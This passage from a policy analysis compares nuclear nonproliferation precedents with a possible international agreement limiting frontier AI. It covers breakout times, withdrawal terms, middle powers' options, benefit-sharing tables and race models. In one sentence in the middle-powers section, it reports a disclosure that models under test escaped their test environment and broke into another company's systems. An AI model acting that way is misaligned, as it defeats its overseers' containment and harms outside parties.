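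*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared security agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and concluded that strong verification is essential. Iran shows that it is not sufficient. From 2016 to 2018, inspectors reported that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States, which had eased sanctions in return, withdrew anyway.

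### Iran's treaty status in December 2026

Iran is still a party to the treaty. A member of its parliament introduced a withdrawal bill on March 28, and a parliamentary spokesman said that membership "has had no benefit for us" (Flatoff, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, 2026). Members were still debating an exit in mid-November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). On November 23, the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a law once the country's leadership decided to leave, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper (Парламентская газета, *Fars*, 2026). Withdrawal takes three months, so even if Iran had given notice the next day, it would not take effect until late February 2027.

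Treaty membership currently gives other countries little assurance. The Associated Press reported that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs, and that inspectors have not verified it since June 2025 (Stephanie Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*). On September 9 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council. Liechtenstein judged sanctions unlikely because Russia and China can veto them (2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). Iran denies any breach and blames the attacks for the lack of access (Xinhua, 2026, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*). Iran's safeguards failures appear to violate Article III, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the treaty has no procedure for deciding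 whether they do.

Analysts who spoke to DW thought Iran gains more from threatening to leave the treaty than from leaving. While it stays in, it can limit inspections and keep its intentions unclear. Formal notice of withdrawal would start a waiting period during which its enemies might attack, and could endanger Russian help with its Bushehr power plant. According to a brief from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026), the war may also have strengthened the case in Tehran for building a bomb, and there is no prospect of full inspections until Iran and the United States reach an agreement.

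### The states that gave weapons up

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. President F. W. de Klerk ordered engineers to dismantle six finished bombs, and the country joined the treaty in 1991. South Africa received no direct payment for disarming. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat had faded, and the government wanted to end its isolation as apartheid ended. Some historians add that the government did not want the African National Congress to inherit the bombs when it took power.

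Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Under a January 1994 deal, Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia, the last of them in 1996, in return for fuel for its power stations and American money for dismantlement. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

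Ukraine probably could not have kept a usable arsenal, since it would have had to replace the launch controls and maintain the warheads under heavy pressure from Washington and Moscow. For a bargain over AI, it is more useful to compare the two things Ukraine received, which were fuel and a promise about its borders. The fuel arrived while the warheads were leaving, so each side could stop if the other did. The promise had to hold after Ukraine had nothing left to withhold, and Russia broke it.

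Libya admitted in 2003 that it had a nuclear weapons programme, handed over its equipment, and regained trade and diplomatic relations. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported the rebels who overthrew and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. His programme was far from producing a bomb, so keeping it might not have saved him. North Korea's government nevertheless cited Libya as proof that disarming invites attack, and other governments can draw the same conclusion without knowing how primitive the programme was.

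### Who would hold out of an AI agreement?

On this record, the state most likely to hold out is a technically capable one that has a rival with the technology, has no protector it trusts, and is important enough to expect forgiveness later. Small payments would not persuade such a state to join. An AI agreement would probably need to offer it security commitments or matching restraint by its rival, and suppliers would need to avoid giving it better terms outside the agreement than members get.

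This prediction rests on three holdouts, and it implies more refusals than occurred. Egypt, for example, ratified the treaty in 1981 despite having fought several wars with Israel. Motives may also differ for AI. A government might refuse because it wants an AI industry rather than because it fears a particular enemy, and the nuclear cases are little help in estimating how many would do so.

### How fast could a state break out?

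Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb after it stopped complying. American officials estimated that the 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. They could estimate this because inspectors had counted the centrifuges and weighed the uranium.

For AI, the answer depends on what the state already holds. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve. A state that has received chips to run AI services can skip that stage. Suppose it has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

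10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. A tenth as many chips could match the 4×10²⁴ FLOP behind DeepSeek-R1 in under two weeks. A state that holds the weights of a frontier model needs no training run at all.

These figures are lower limits because they leave out data, failed runs and skilled engineers. No country without an AI industry has yet tried to do this work. The nuclear comparison is also weak, because a bomb built to a 1945 design still works as a nuclear weapon, whereas a model that matches last year's frontier may give its owner little advantage over states that have moved on. Under a worldwide halt, however, a state that cheated could take the lead just by passing the level at which the others had stopped.

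Gaps in inspection would also do more harm under an AI agreement than under the nuclear treaty. The IAEA can no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made after 2021, but it could at least look for the machines. After a few weeks without monitoring, AI inspectors could recount the chips but still not know what models had been trained on them or where copies of those models had gone.

### What should a withdrawal clause require?

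Article X of the nuclear treaty does not mention the reactors, fuel or training that a departing state has received. In 2009, Security Council Resolution 1887 encouraged suppliers to write into their contracts a right to take back equipment and material if the buyer leaves or breaks its safeguards agreement. An AI agreement could require the same right for chips. The right would be of little use if the chips were in a country that had expelled the inspectors, so the supplier would need to be able to disable them remotely or keep them on territory it trusts. Hosted access avoids this problem. Suppliers should hand over model weights only if they could tolerate a former member keeping them.

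Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on construction times, so that members could respond if an outsider acquired enough chips to catch up. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, and it suits a leading state that wants to be free to resume development. But a notice period alone gives little protection against the withdrawal of a state that has received chips in exchange for restraint, as North Korea's one-day notice showed. A better rule would stop new benefits on the day of the notice, keep inspectors in place, and release the state only after they had confirmed that the supplied chips were gone or disabled.

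Even without a withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows states to leave an agreement after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify. Finke also warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. Iran has stayed in the nuclear treaty but refused inspection. Strict exit terms would make that option more attractive unless a state that shut out inspectors automatically lost the same benefits as one that left.

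The clause also has to cover a supplier that stops delivering. Paragraph 26 of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal gave Iran grounds to respond but did not settle which limits it could drop or how quickly, and Britain, France and Germany did not accept Iran's reading. An AI agreement could list in advance the steps a state may take, starting with those it can undo, such as holding more chips than its quota. Training a forbidden model should come last, because inspectors could not be sure that the state had deleted every copy once deliveries resumed.

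## Which states would be asked to give up frontier AI, and when would they agree?

An agreement modelled on the nuclear treaty would ask about 190 governments to promise not to develop frontier AI. Most of them could not develop it anyway, so they would give up little. The hard negotiations would be with a much smaller group of countries that have AI companies, large data centres or a place in the chip supply chain. The United States and China would also have to decide what limits, if any, they would accept themselves.

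### What each group would give up

The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of computing power at about 75 percent, compared with 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union. If an agreement let both countries continue developing frontier AI, they would mainly give up the freedom to stop supplying other states when it became inconvenient. Under a worldwide halt, they would give up more than any other country.

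A second group of states has developers or data centres that might one day reach the frontier. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) count a country as hosting a frontier developer if a company based there has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold from a Californian law. They treat France, home of Mistral, and Canada, home of Cohere, as borderline cases because, by outside estimates, neither company had reached it by July 30, 2026. Several other governments are paying for models, or for data centres that could train them. The table combines figures from Woodward and Rogoyski, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, and gives the size of sites in gigawatts (GW) of electric power.

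| State | Developer or programme | Announced capacity |
|---|---|---|
| France and the EU | Mistral | EU tender for up to seven large AI data centres |
| Canada | Cohere | Sites of 2.4 and 1.2 GW |
| South Korea | Sovereign AI Foundation Model project | Sites of 3 and 1 GW |
| Japan | Noetra, for robotics and industry | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models | A 5 GW campus |
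| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a state-backed company | Sites of 1.5, 1 and 1 GW |
| India | Sarvam, for Indian languages | Sites of 3, 1 and 1 GW |

Much of this capacity does not exist yet. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seemed to hold less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. South Korea had no major known concentration of AI chips in operation. The country does better on models. Brookings cites a count of eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones.

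Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no other state is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. These governments would therefore be giving up plans for a frontier AI industry more than an existing one. How much they lose also depends on the training compute limit that negotiators choose. A ban on training above 10²⁶ FLOP would not have blocked any model Mistral or Cohere had trained by July, whereas the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the MIRI draft would probably forbid their larger models.

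India may be the hardest state in the table to persuade, even though its government has concentrated on using AI in health and education rather than on reaching the frontier. Its rival China develops frontier AI, it has no defence alliance, and it refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts most states more tightly than a few.

Advanced AI chips depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip plants. South Korean companies supply much of the high-bandwidth memory used in the chips, and Japanese companies supply wafers, materials and production equipment. An agreement would ask these four states to turn away customers in non-member countries, and chip controls would not work without their cooperation. Because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, its participation would probably need a special arrangement, similar to the one involving the United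 States under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites.

Most other countries would give up very little. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training out of reach for a country that starts with almost nothing. Such a country can run open-weight or licensed models on its own machines and adapt them to its languages for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a ban on frontier training would still allow this. The MIRI draft would be more restrictive. It forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, so even a modest university cluster would have to move into one.

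### The participation condition

For AI, the test of whether a state should join has to allow for the chance that the promised access will not last. It can take this form:

qB − (1 − q)L + T ≥ O.

B is the value of the promised access, and q is the chance that suppliers honour the promise. L is the loss if they cut the state off after its hospitals, banks and ministries have come to depend on the service. T is the side payments (money, technology or other goods) that a state receives for joining. O is the outside option, including any national AI programme.

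Suppose B is 100, L is 50, T is 10 and O is 70. If q is 0.8, joining is worth 80 − 10 + 10 = 80, which is more than O, so the state joins. If q is 0.7, joining is worth only 70 − 15 + 10 = 65, so the state refuses. The break-even point is about 0.73. Suppliers can make up for a little doubt with money, since at q = 0.7 raising the side payment T from 10 to 15 would be enough. At q = 0.5 they would have to pay 45. Governments had reason to lower their estimates of q in June 2026, when an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer.

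O is easy to get wrong because it includes everything a state can obtain without signing. If any company can already buy the same hosted model, access to it counts on both sides of the condition, so promising it in the agreement gives a state no further reason to sign. Freely downloadable models also raise O. Suppliers must therefore offer members better terms than the market does, or give non-members worse ones.

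A national programme adds to O only its expected value, which is the chance of success times the value of success, minus the cost. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right about the chances, this is small for nearly every middle power. But governments act on their own estimates of this value. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, warns in *Import Imperatives* that a government that has put a few hundred million into a national frontier project will be tempted to wait another year or two for results, because admitting failure is embarrassing.

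For a poor state with no programme, O might be only 20 on the same scale. It would join without any side payment even if it thought the promise had only an even chance of being kept, since 50 − 25 = 25, which is more than 20. Many such states may therefore join without side payments, but their membership adds little restraint.

### When does other states' restraint count?

The condition so far leaves out safety. A state that fears superintelligence or a rival's AI gains when others hold back their AI development. This gain belongs in the sum only if the state has to join the agreement to get it.

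Economists have studied the same problem in climate treaties. In the standard model, described in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), some countries form a coalition and then all countries choose their emissions. The coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Stable coalitions tend to be small, because a country that stays out benefits from the members' emissions cuts without making its own.

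The state that refused at q = 0.7 valued joining at 65 and staying out at 70. Suppose the other states' restraint is worth a further 30 to it. If the agreement will hold whatever this state does, it gets the 30 either way and still refuses. If its refusal would certainly wreck the agreement, it gets the 30 only by joining, which raises the value of joining to 95. Between these cases, the advantage of joining grows by 30 times the chance that a refusal would wreck the agreement. The state joins once that chance reaches one in six, which is enough to close the gap of 5. A refusal by the Netherlands or South Korea could easily carry that much risk, but a refusal by Uruguay could not.

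Negotiators can raise that chance by having an agreement take effect only once certain named states have ratified it, but any one of those states can then block it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests named 44 such states and has never come into force.

Free riding by a country like Uruguay would do less harm than it does in climate policy, because a country that cannot build frontier AI adds little danger by staying out of an agreement. A state close to the frontier is a bigger problem, because it would enjoy the safety that the others provide and get a chance to overtake them.

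For the United States and China, the safety gain counts in full, because a halt could not survive either one's refusal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats their decision as a choice between cooperating on equal terms, worth 1, and racing. In a simplified version, where losing the race and catastrophe are both worth nothing, a state prefers to cooperate if

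1 ≥ w(1 − d)V,

where w is its chance of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and V is the value of winning. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning that puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent will cooperate only if V is no more than about 1.67.

The 2025 analysis finds that joining can still make sense for a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning, given plausible values, and that the weaker side could offer concessions. But a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might set V at 5, and in the simplified version it would cooperate only if it put the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent or more. That threshold is lower if the government regards extinction as much worse than losing, as most presumably would. The leader's decision depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the technology is, and benefit sharing does little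 to change that.

### What should middle powers do?

Writers who advise middle powers disagree about whether these countries should seek access to frontier AI, build it together, or try to stop it.

Leicht prefers importing frontier AI. In *Import Imperatives* he recommends government-backed contracts with several foreign developers, and considers three ways suppliers could abuse their position. They could raise prices, which a country can resist by using software that lets it switch between models. They could ration supply when computing power is short, which is less damaging if the country draws on data centres in several places. Or they could cut the country off altogether. He suggests preparing for a cutoff with secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a second-rank developer such as Mistral that European allies could share as a fallback. He accepts that some risk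 would remain. In the participation condition, most of these measures mainly reduce L and have less effect on q.

Forethought, a research organisation, wants middle powers to bargain harder by offering to supply chips, host data centres and support American foreign policy in return for guaranteed access, while being ready to turn to China if Washington refuses. The threat would ultimately involve selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, which Forethought admits is far beyond what politicians would now consider. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a gentler version, in which a state commits itself to one superpower in return for preferential treatment, as the United Arab Emirates has done. Such a state has few alternatives if its patron's priorities change, and it loses access to the other superpower's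 technology.

A country that imports AI also has no say in how developers train their models or how fast they proceed. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, cites OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. A state that joined a bargain might reasonably ask for both a service contract and a vote on safety rules.

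Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey favour a joint project instead, as do Abecassis and colleagues. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so countries can share that cost and each pay for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, although that count includes emigrants whom a project would have to persuade to return.

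Estimates of the cost of competing at the frontier differ enormously. Abecassis and colleagues projected that by 2028 the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates $500 billion over four years, mainly because he includes all the experiments and staff of a competitive laboratory. About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to house them would cost $275–300 billion. He adds $80 billion to maintain support among voters and industries, $65 billion for staff, $25 billion to buy existing companies and $25 billion to rent computing power at the start. Most of the rest is for energy and foreign coding agents. Leicht calls his figures guesses, but the larger total is probably the better guide to what staying at the frontier requires. He told Reed (2026) in an interview that he expected each six months of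 delay to add about $100 billion.

Access to chips and computing capacity might be a bigger obstacle than money. The project would need American chips, and the United States would have reason to withhold them. Leicht suggests that members threaten in return to withhold lithography machines, materials and memory. Brookings advises against using these supplies as leverage because that would invite a confrontation. Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the most likely members, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their ties to Washington. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's operational AI compute at about a tenth of America's. New techniques let data centres in different countries share a training run, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of them at the scale of the largest models.

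Leicht himself predicts that governments will not pay. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's essay but worries that people will use it to argue for doing nothing. Brookings recommends a smaller effort, focused on AI for robotics, power grids and other critical systems, where buyers care who controls the supplier.

A successful joint project would create another frontier power, which a nonproliferation bargain is meant to prevent. Planning one could still help middle powers negotiate, because it would raise O and oblige the frontier states to offer more. That works only if Washington and Beijing believe the project will be funded, and so far they have little reason to.

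Under the most radical proposal, middle powers would form a coalition to prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere, without waiting for either frontier state. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders, and impose heavier sanctions as outsiders' research became more dangerous. In the extreme case, they would claim a right of self-defence against a country about to build superintelligence. One version would take effect once members had 20 percent of the world's output and 20 percent of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia easily meet the output threshold but have less than 10 percent of the world's population, so they would need India or several other large countries to join.

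Such a coalition would have some leverage. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht says middle powers might be tempted to slow AI by restricting exports of ASML's machines, though this might not suit the economic interests of the Netherlands or the EU. Washington could also offer members separate deals or threaten them one at a time. And a superpower that thought it was two or three years from a decisive advantage might accept severe economic losses to reach it. The plan makes sense only for governments that fear superintelligence more than American and Chinese retaliation, and no government has yet acted as if it does.

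### Does everyone have to join?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt can work without every country if the coalition behind it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and remote access to them. The team is answering the common objection that a country outside the halt would carry on. Without chips, a non-member could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Any chips it already had would wear out and become obsolete, and it could not buy more. The team says no outside country could realistically make its own state-of-the-art chips if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies.

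The coalition would also try to discourage states from staying out. Members could use its computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less towards the cost. Non-members would lose access to chips and could not sell their AI services in member countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related proposal, in which an international organisation certifies states that meet safety standards, and certified states restrict AI trade with the rest. These measures lower O and partly address the free-rider problem, because a state outside would still benefit from the safety but lose the trade.

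The argument is convincing for countries that have few chips, but weaker for those that acquire many before the controls begin. Leicht estimates that 3 million advanced chips need five or six gigawatts, so the planned Emirati campus alone could hold nearly as many chips as his entire frontier project. The MIRI team accepts that countries with very large stocks of chips must be members. An agreement with partial membership can therefore leave out Uruguay but not the Emirates, and the list of indispensable states grows as more large data centres open.

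Better algorithms could also weaken the coalition's control. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a country with a thousandth of the chips needed today would have enough in a little over six years. It would probably take longer, because that rate reflects the work of researchers worldwide, most of whom would be in countries that had banned such work. But some might move to non-member countries, and the MIRI team concedes that even a few leading researchers could greatly help a programme there. The team proposes making it illegal for members' citizens to assist banned research anywhere.

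The team lists other ways outsiders could cause trouble. Members could hide forbidden work in a non-member country. Companies free of safety rules could undercut those that obey them, and the companies losing business would lobby their governments to leave the coalition. Someone would also have to pay to monitor all the non-members, and that burden would be heaviest at the start, when the coalition was smallest.

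For countries that refuse and try to build superintelligence, the team proposes sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of hardware. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with such states, though neither case is encouraging. An AI coalition that included both frontier states would control supplies more tightly than anyone controlled uranium, but it might have less time, since a single success by an outsider could defeat its purpose.

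## What benefits could be offered?

A government could be offered several kinds of benefit in return for giving up frontier AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides them into the resources needed to build AI, access to finished models, and money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) adds security assurances and some say in how the leading state develops and uses its AI, which it calls "seats at the table".

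The same benefit can be very valuable to one state and almost worthless to another. The ratings below are rough judgements, and "poor state" means a low-income country with no AI industry.

| Benefit | Worth to a middle power | Worth to a poor state | Can suppliers withhold it from non-members? | Can they take it back? | Main added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | Low without power and engineers | Yes, while few firms make them | Only with remote locks | A head start on a forbidden model |
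| Cloud computing | Fairly high | Moderate | Yes | Yes, at once | Hidden training runs |
| Know-how and training | High | Moderate, if the engineers stay | Partly | No | Faster progress to the frontier |
| Hosted access | Low, unless it beats the market | High, if cheap | Yes | Yes, at once | Misuse and dependence |
| Weights | High | Moderate | Until somebody leaks them | No | Misuse that nobody can stop |
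| Money | Low in likely amounts | High | Yes | Future payments only | Small, though money buys chips |
| Shares in AI companies | Moderate | High | Yes | Only by freezing or seizing them | Owners profit from faster development |
| Security assurances | High for a threatened state | Depends on its enemies | Mostly | Yes | A war for the guarantor |
| A share in decisions | High | High, if the vote counts | Yes | If the rules allow it | Delay and leaked secrets |

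### Resources and access to models

Chips are most valuable to the states that could do the most harm with them. A middle power with engineers, electricity and data can use them immediately, including for a model the agreement forbids. Poor countries often lack these other resources. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

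Cloud computing is safer to offer because the provider keeps control, as with hosted access, and can look for signs that a customer is training a large model. Dennis and colleagues suggest subsidies for developers, or a shared pool of compute similar to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states built together. Either would use chips that the frontier states' own companies want. This should be much less of a problem under a worldwide halt, since companies would need far fewer chips for training and could use the freed chips to run models for other countries.

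Offering access to models raises a different problem, because most countries already have it. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all available in most of the world, with exceptions such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For poor countries, the main obstacle is price. A ChatGPT Plus subscription, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a million tokens (word fragments) of input and a million of output cost $18, or about 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia.

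A discount would therefore have some value, though companies may offer one without a treaty. Dennis and colleagues noted that no leading developer had set prices by local income, but in August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India at 399 rupees a month. A middle power can already afford the normal price, so it would care more about early access to new models and guaranteed capacity when demand is high.

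Justen lists several ways the United States could share models while keeping a lead. It could offer models one to three generations old, narrow models for a field such as medicine, or a powerful model that runs slowly and under supervision. Each limit makes the model safer to share but less attractive to the recipient, especially if a free model can do the same work.

Suppliers could instead create something to offer by restricting what they now sell. Dennis and colleagues describe how a frontier state might impose trade controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then relax them for governments that sign. They class this as coercion. The nuclear suppliers' export rules worked the same way. This approach can be effective, but a government that signs ends up with roughly the access it had before the controls, so calling all of that access a benefit would be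 misleading.

### Security assurances and a share in decisions

The security benefits Justen describes include protection in a war, help against terrorism, and tools for defending computer networks or detecting biological weapons. The leading state could also promise not to build certain offensive systems. Any of these may matter more than chips to a government with a dangerous neighbour, but they are worth little to a state with no serious enemy. Defence guarantees likewise seem to have mattered more than aid in the nuclear treaty.

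Defensive tools are weaker bargaining chips than defence guarantees, because the giver often wants everybody to have them. The United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, since a collision in orbit endangers everyone's satellites. Members would likewise be less safe if they denied a non-member a system for detecting new diseases.

The leading state could give other governments a small share in decisions by briefing them regularly, inviting their scientists to work on safety, or letting them add to the tests that a new model must pass. It would concede much more by giving them a vote on whether to train or release one. Many governments now have no voice. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN review of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, which found that the G7 countries took part in all seven and 118 countries took part in none. Unlike money or chips, a vote would also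 let a forgoing state influence the danger itself.

Justen separates benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power largely unchanged, from power sharing, which changes it. The boundary is blurry, but the distinction matters for states with serious AI programmes. Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade China to stop, because China would fear that the United States might break its promise and keep sole control of a decisive technology. A vote or a defence technology that the United States could not later neutralise might be enough, though the United States has obvious reasons to prefer offers that leave the balance of power largely as it is.

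Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are sceptical that such offers would empower poorer countries. They expect the United States and China to use benefits to win allies, as both do with foreign aid, and they warn that sharing can make recipients dependent. They suggest that a country with a large market could bargain for more. India, which they describe as OpenAI's second-largest market, might demand both access to frontier models and the means to develop such models at home. A nonproliferation agreement could include access but would have to exclude the means of development, even though India may want those most.

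### When does sharing start a race?

Dennis and colleagues argue that sharing the gains from AI can make a race less intense, because the loser is then less badly off. Sharing the technology itself may do the opposite, by bringing a lagging state close enough to compete. For this second point they draw on *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), which models two states that each want to be first to deploy a powerful but risky technology.

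Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level each round. It can wait or deploy any version up to its current level. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race. If a state is below level 3, deploying the most powerful version available to it also raises the risk of a disaster that harms both sides, but a state at level 3 can deploy safely. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e, which the paper calls enmity, is between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

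Suppose that the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. What happens if the laggard catches up depends on e and on how good its weaker version is:

- With low enmity, both sides wait until the technology is safe, and catching up makes no difference.
- With moderate enmity, or a laggard whose version has little chance of winning, the laggard holds back while it is behind. If it catches up, both sides deploy a cautious version early and the risk of disaster rises. Here a gift of technology draws the laggard into the race.
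- With high enmity and a capable laggard, the laggard gambles while it is behind. Catching up lowers the risk, because it can then reach the same capability more safely.

These results need a cautious version with a low risk, a bold version with a middling one, and technical progress that is either very slow or very fast. Under those conditions both sides wait if

e × p ≤ 2r,

where p is the chance that one attempt with the weaker version settles the race, by victory or disaster, and r is the chance that the cautious version causes a disaster. If p is 0.12 and r is 0.01, they wait as long as e is no more than about 0.17.

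Stafford and colleagues did not model payments, but one is easy to add. Suppose the winner pays the loser an amount s, which lowers the winner's payoff by as much as it raises the loser's. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to e − 2s. Enmity is measured relative to the gap between winning and disaster, which shrinks from 1 to 1 − s, so enmity becomes (e − 2s)/(1 − s). With e = 0.30 and no payment, the two states would take risks. A payment of 0.08 reduces enmity to 0.14/0.92, or about 0.15, and both would wait. This is an argument for sharing winnings, but it assumes that the loser trusts the winner to pay.

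The danger of sharing technology therefore depends on who receives it. A friendly middle power has little reason to gamble, whether or not it receives help. The worrying recipient is a moderately hostile state that has stayed out of the race because it was too far behind. Enmity between the United States and China might be high enough that a closer race would be safer, but Stafford and colleagues caution against deliberately managing the gap between them and think that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, less enmity never raises the lowest achievable risk.

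Even sharing safety research can be risky. In one of their examples, with e set to 0.3, both states are cautious when the bold version carries a 21 percent risk of disaster. If research cuts that risk to 16 percent, both deploy the bold version at every stage, which makes a disaster more likely overall.

A second working paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), is less encouraging about using money to keep a laggard out of the race. While the laggard does no research, the leader moves further ahead, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. Expecting this, the laggard would resume racing before that point. The leader would expect that too and stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal fails from the start.

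Sharing technology can avoid this problem. If the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, the gap stays constant and the laggard can always threaten to start racing again. Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary advances come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is probably far off, technology deals work where payments fail. In other cases, only payments work. The size of the gap also matters. In one example, a deal is possible only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers not to share.

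The two models differ about money mainly because the calculation with s assumes the leader keeps paying, while Stafford and Trager allow it to stop. Hosted access is probably more like money than technology, since a country learns little about building a model by using one. Payments could keep a laggard out of the race for long only if something other than its fading threat to compete kept the leader paying.

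### The Windfall Clause

Committing to a payment before anybody knows who will win can make it more dependable. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies pledge to give away part of any extreme profits. The amount would depend on a company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Portion owed on profit within the bracket |
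|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with an income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1 percent of its profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of about $488 billion.

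The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, already earns enough to reach the second bracket. Xinhua reported that Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter it announced in November 2026. Four such quarters would total $261.2 billion. If gross world product is about $120 trillion, the first $120 billion is exempt, and Nvidia would owe 1 percent of the other $141.2 billion, or about $1.4 billion a year. It would owe about $1.5 billion if world product were $110 trillion, and about $1.3 billion if it were $130 trillion.

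That is about half a percent of its profit, and less than half the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The 20 percent rate would start at an annual profit of $1.2 trillion, more than four times Nvidia's current annualized profit. A company at that threshold would owe only $10.8 billion. The clause could fund useful aid today, but it could not raise enough to compensate a middle power for abandoning an AI industry.

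O'Keefe and colleagues kept the early cost low so that companies would sign. They estimated that for a company with a 1 percent chance of such a windfall by 2060, the pledge had an expected present cost of about $649 million in 2010 dollars, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The low early cost also supports their legal argument, because American courts usually defer to directors about donations and judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time. A small expected cost should therefore be acceptable even if the eventual payment is enormous. The argument gets weaker as the windfall gets closer. Nvidia's directors, for example, would be giving away money that the company already earns.

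### What have OpenAI and Anthropic committed?

OpenAI once had something similar to a windfall clause. It capped what investors could earn, and any return above the cap would have gone to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it reorganised and dropped the caps. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received shares and a right to more shares if the price rises enough.

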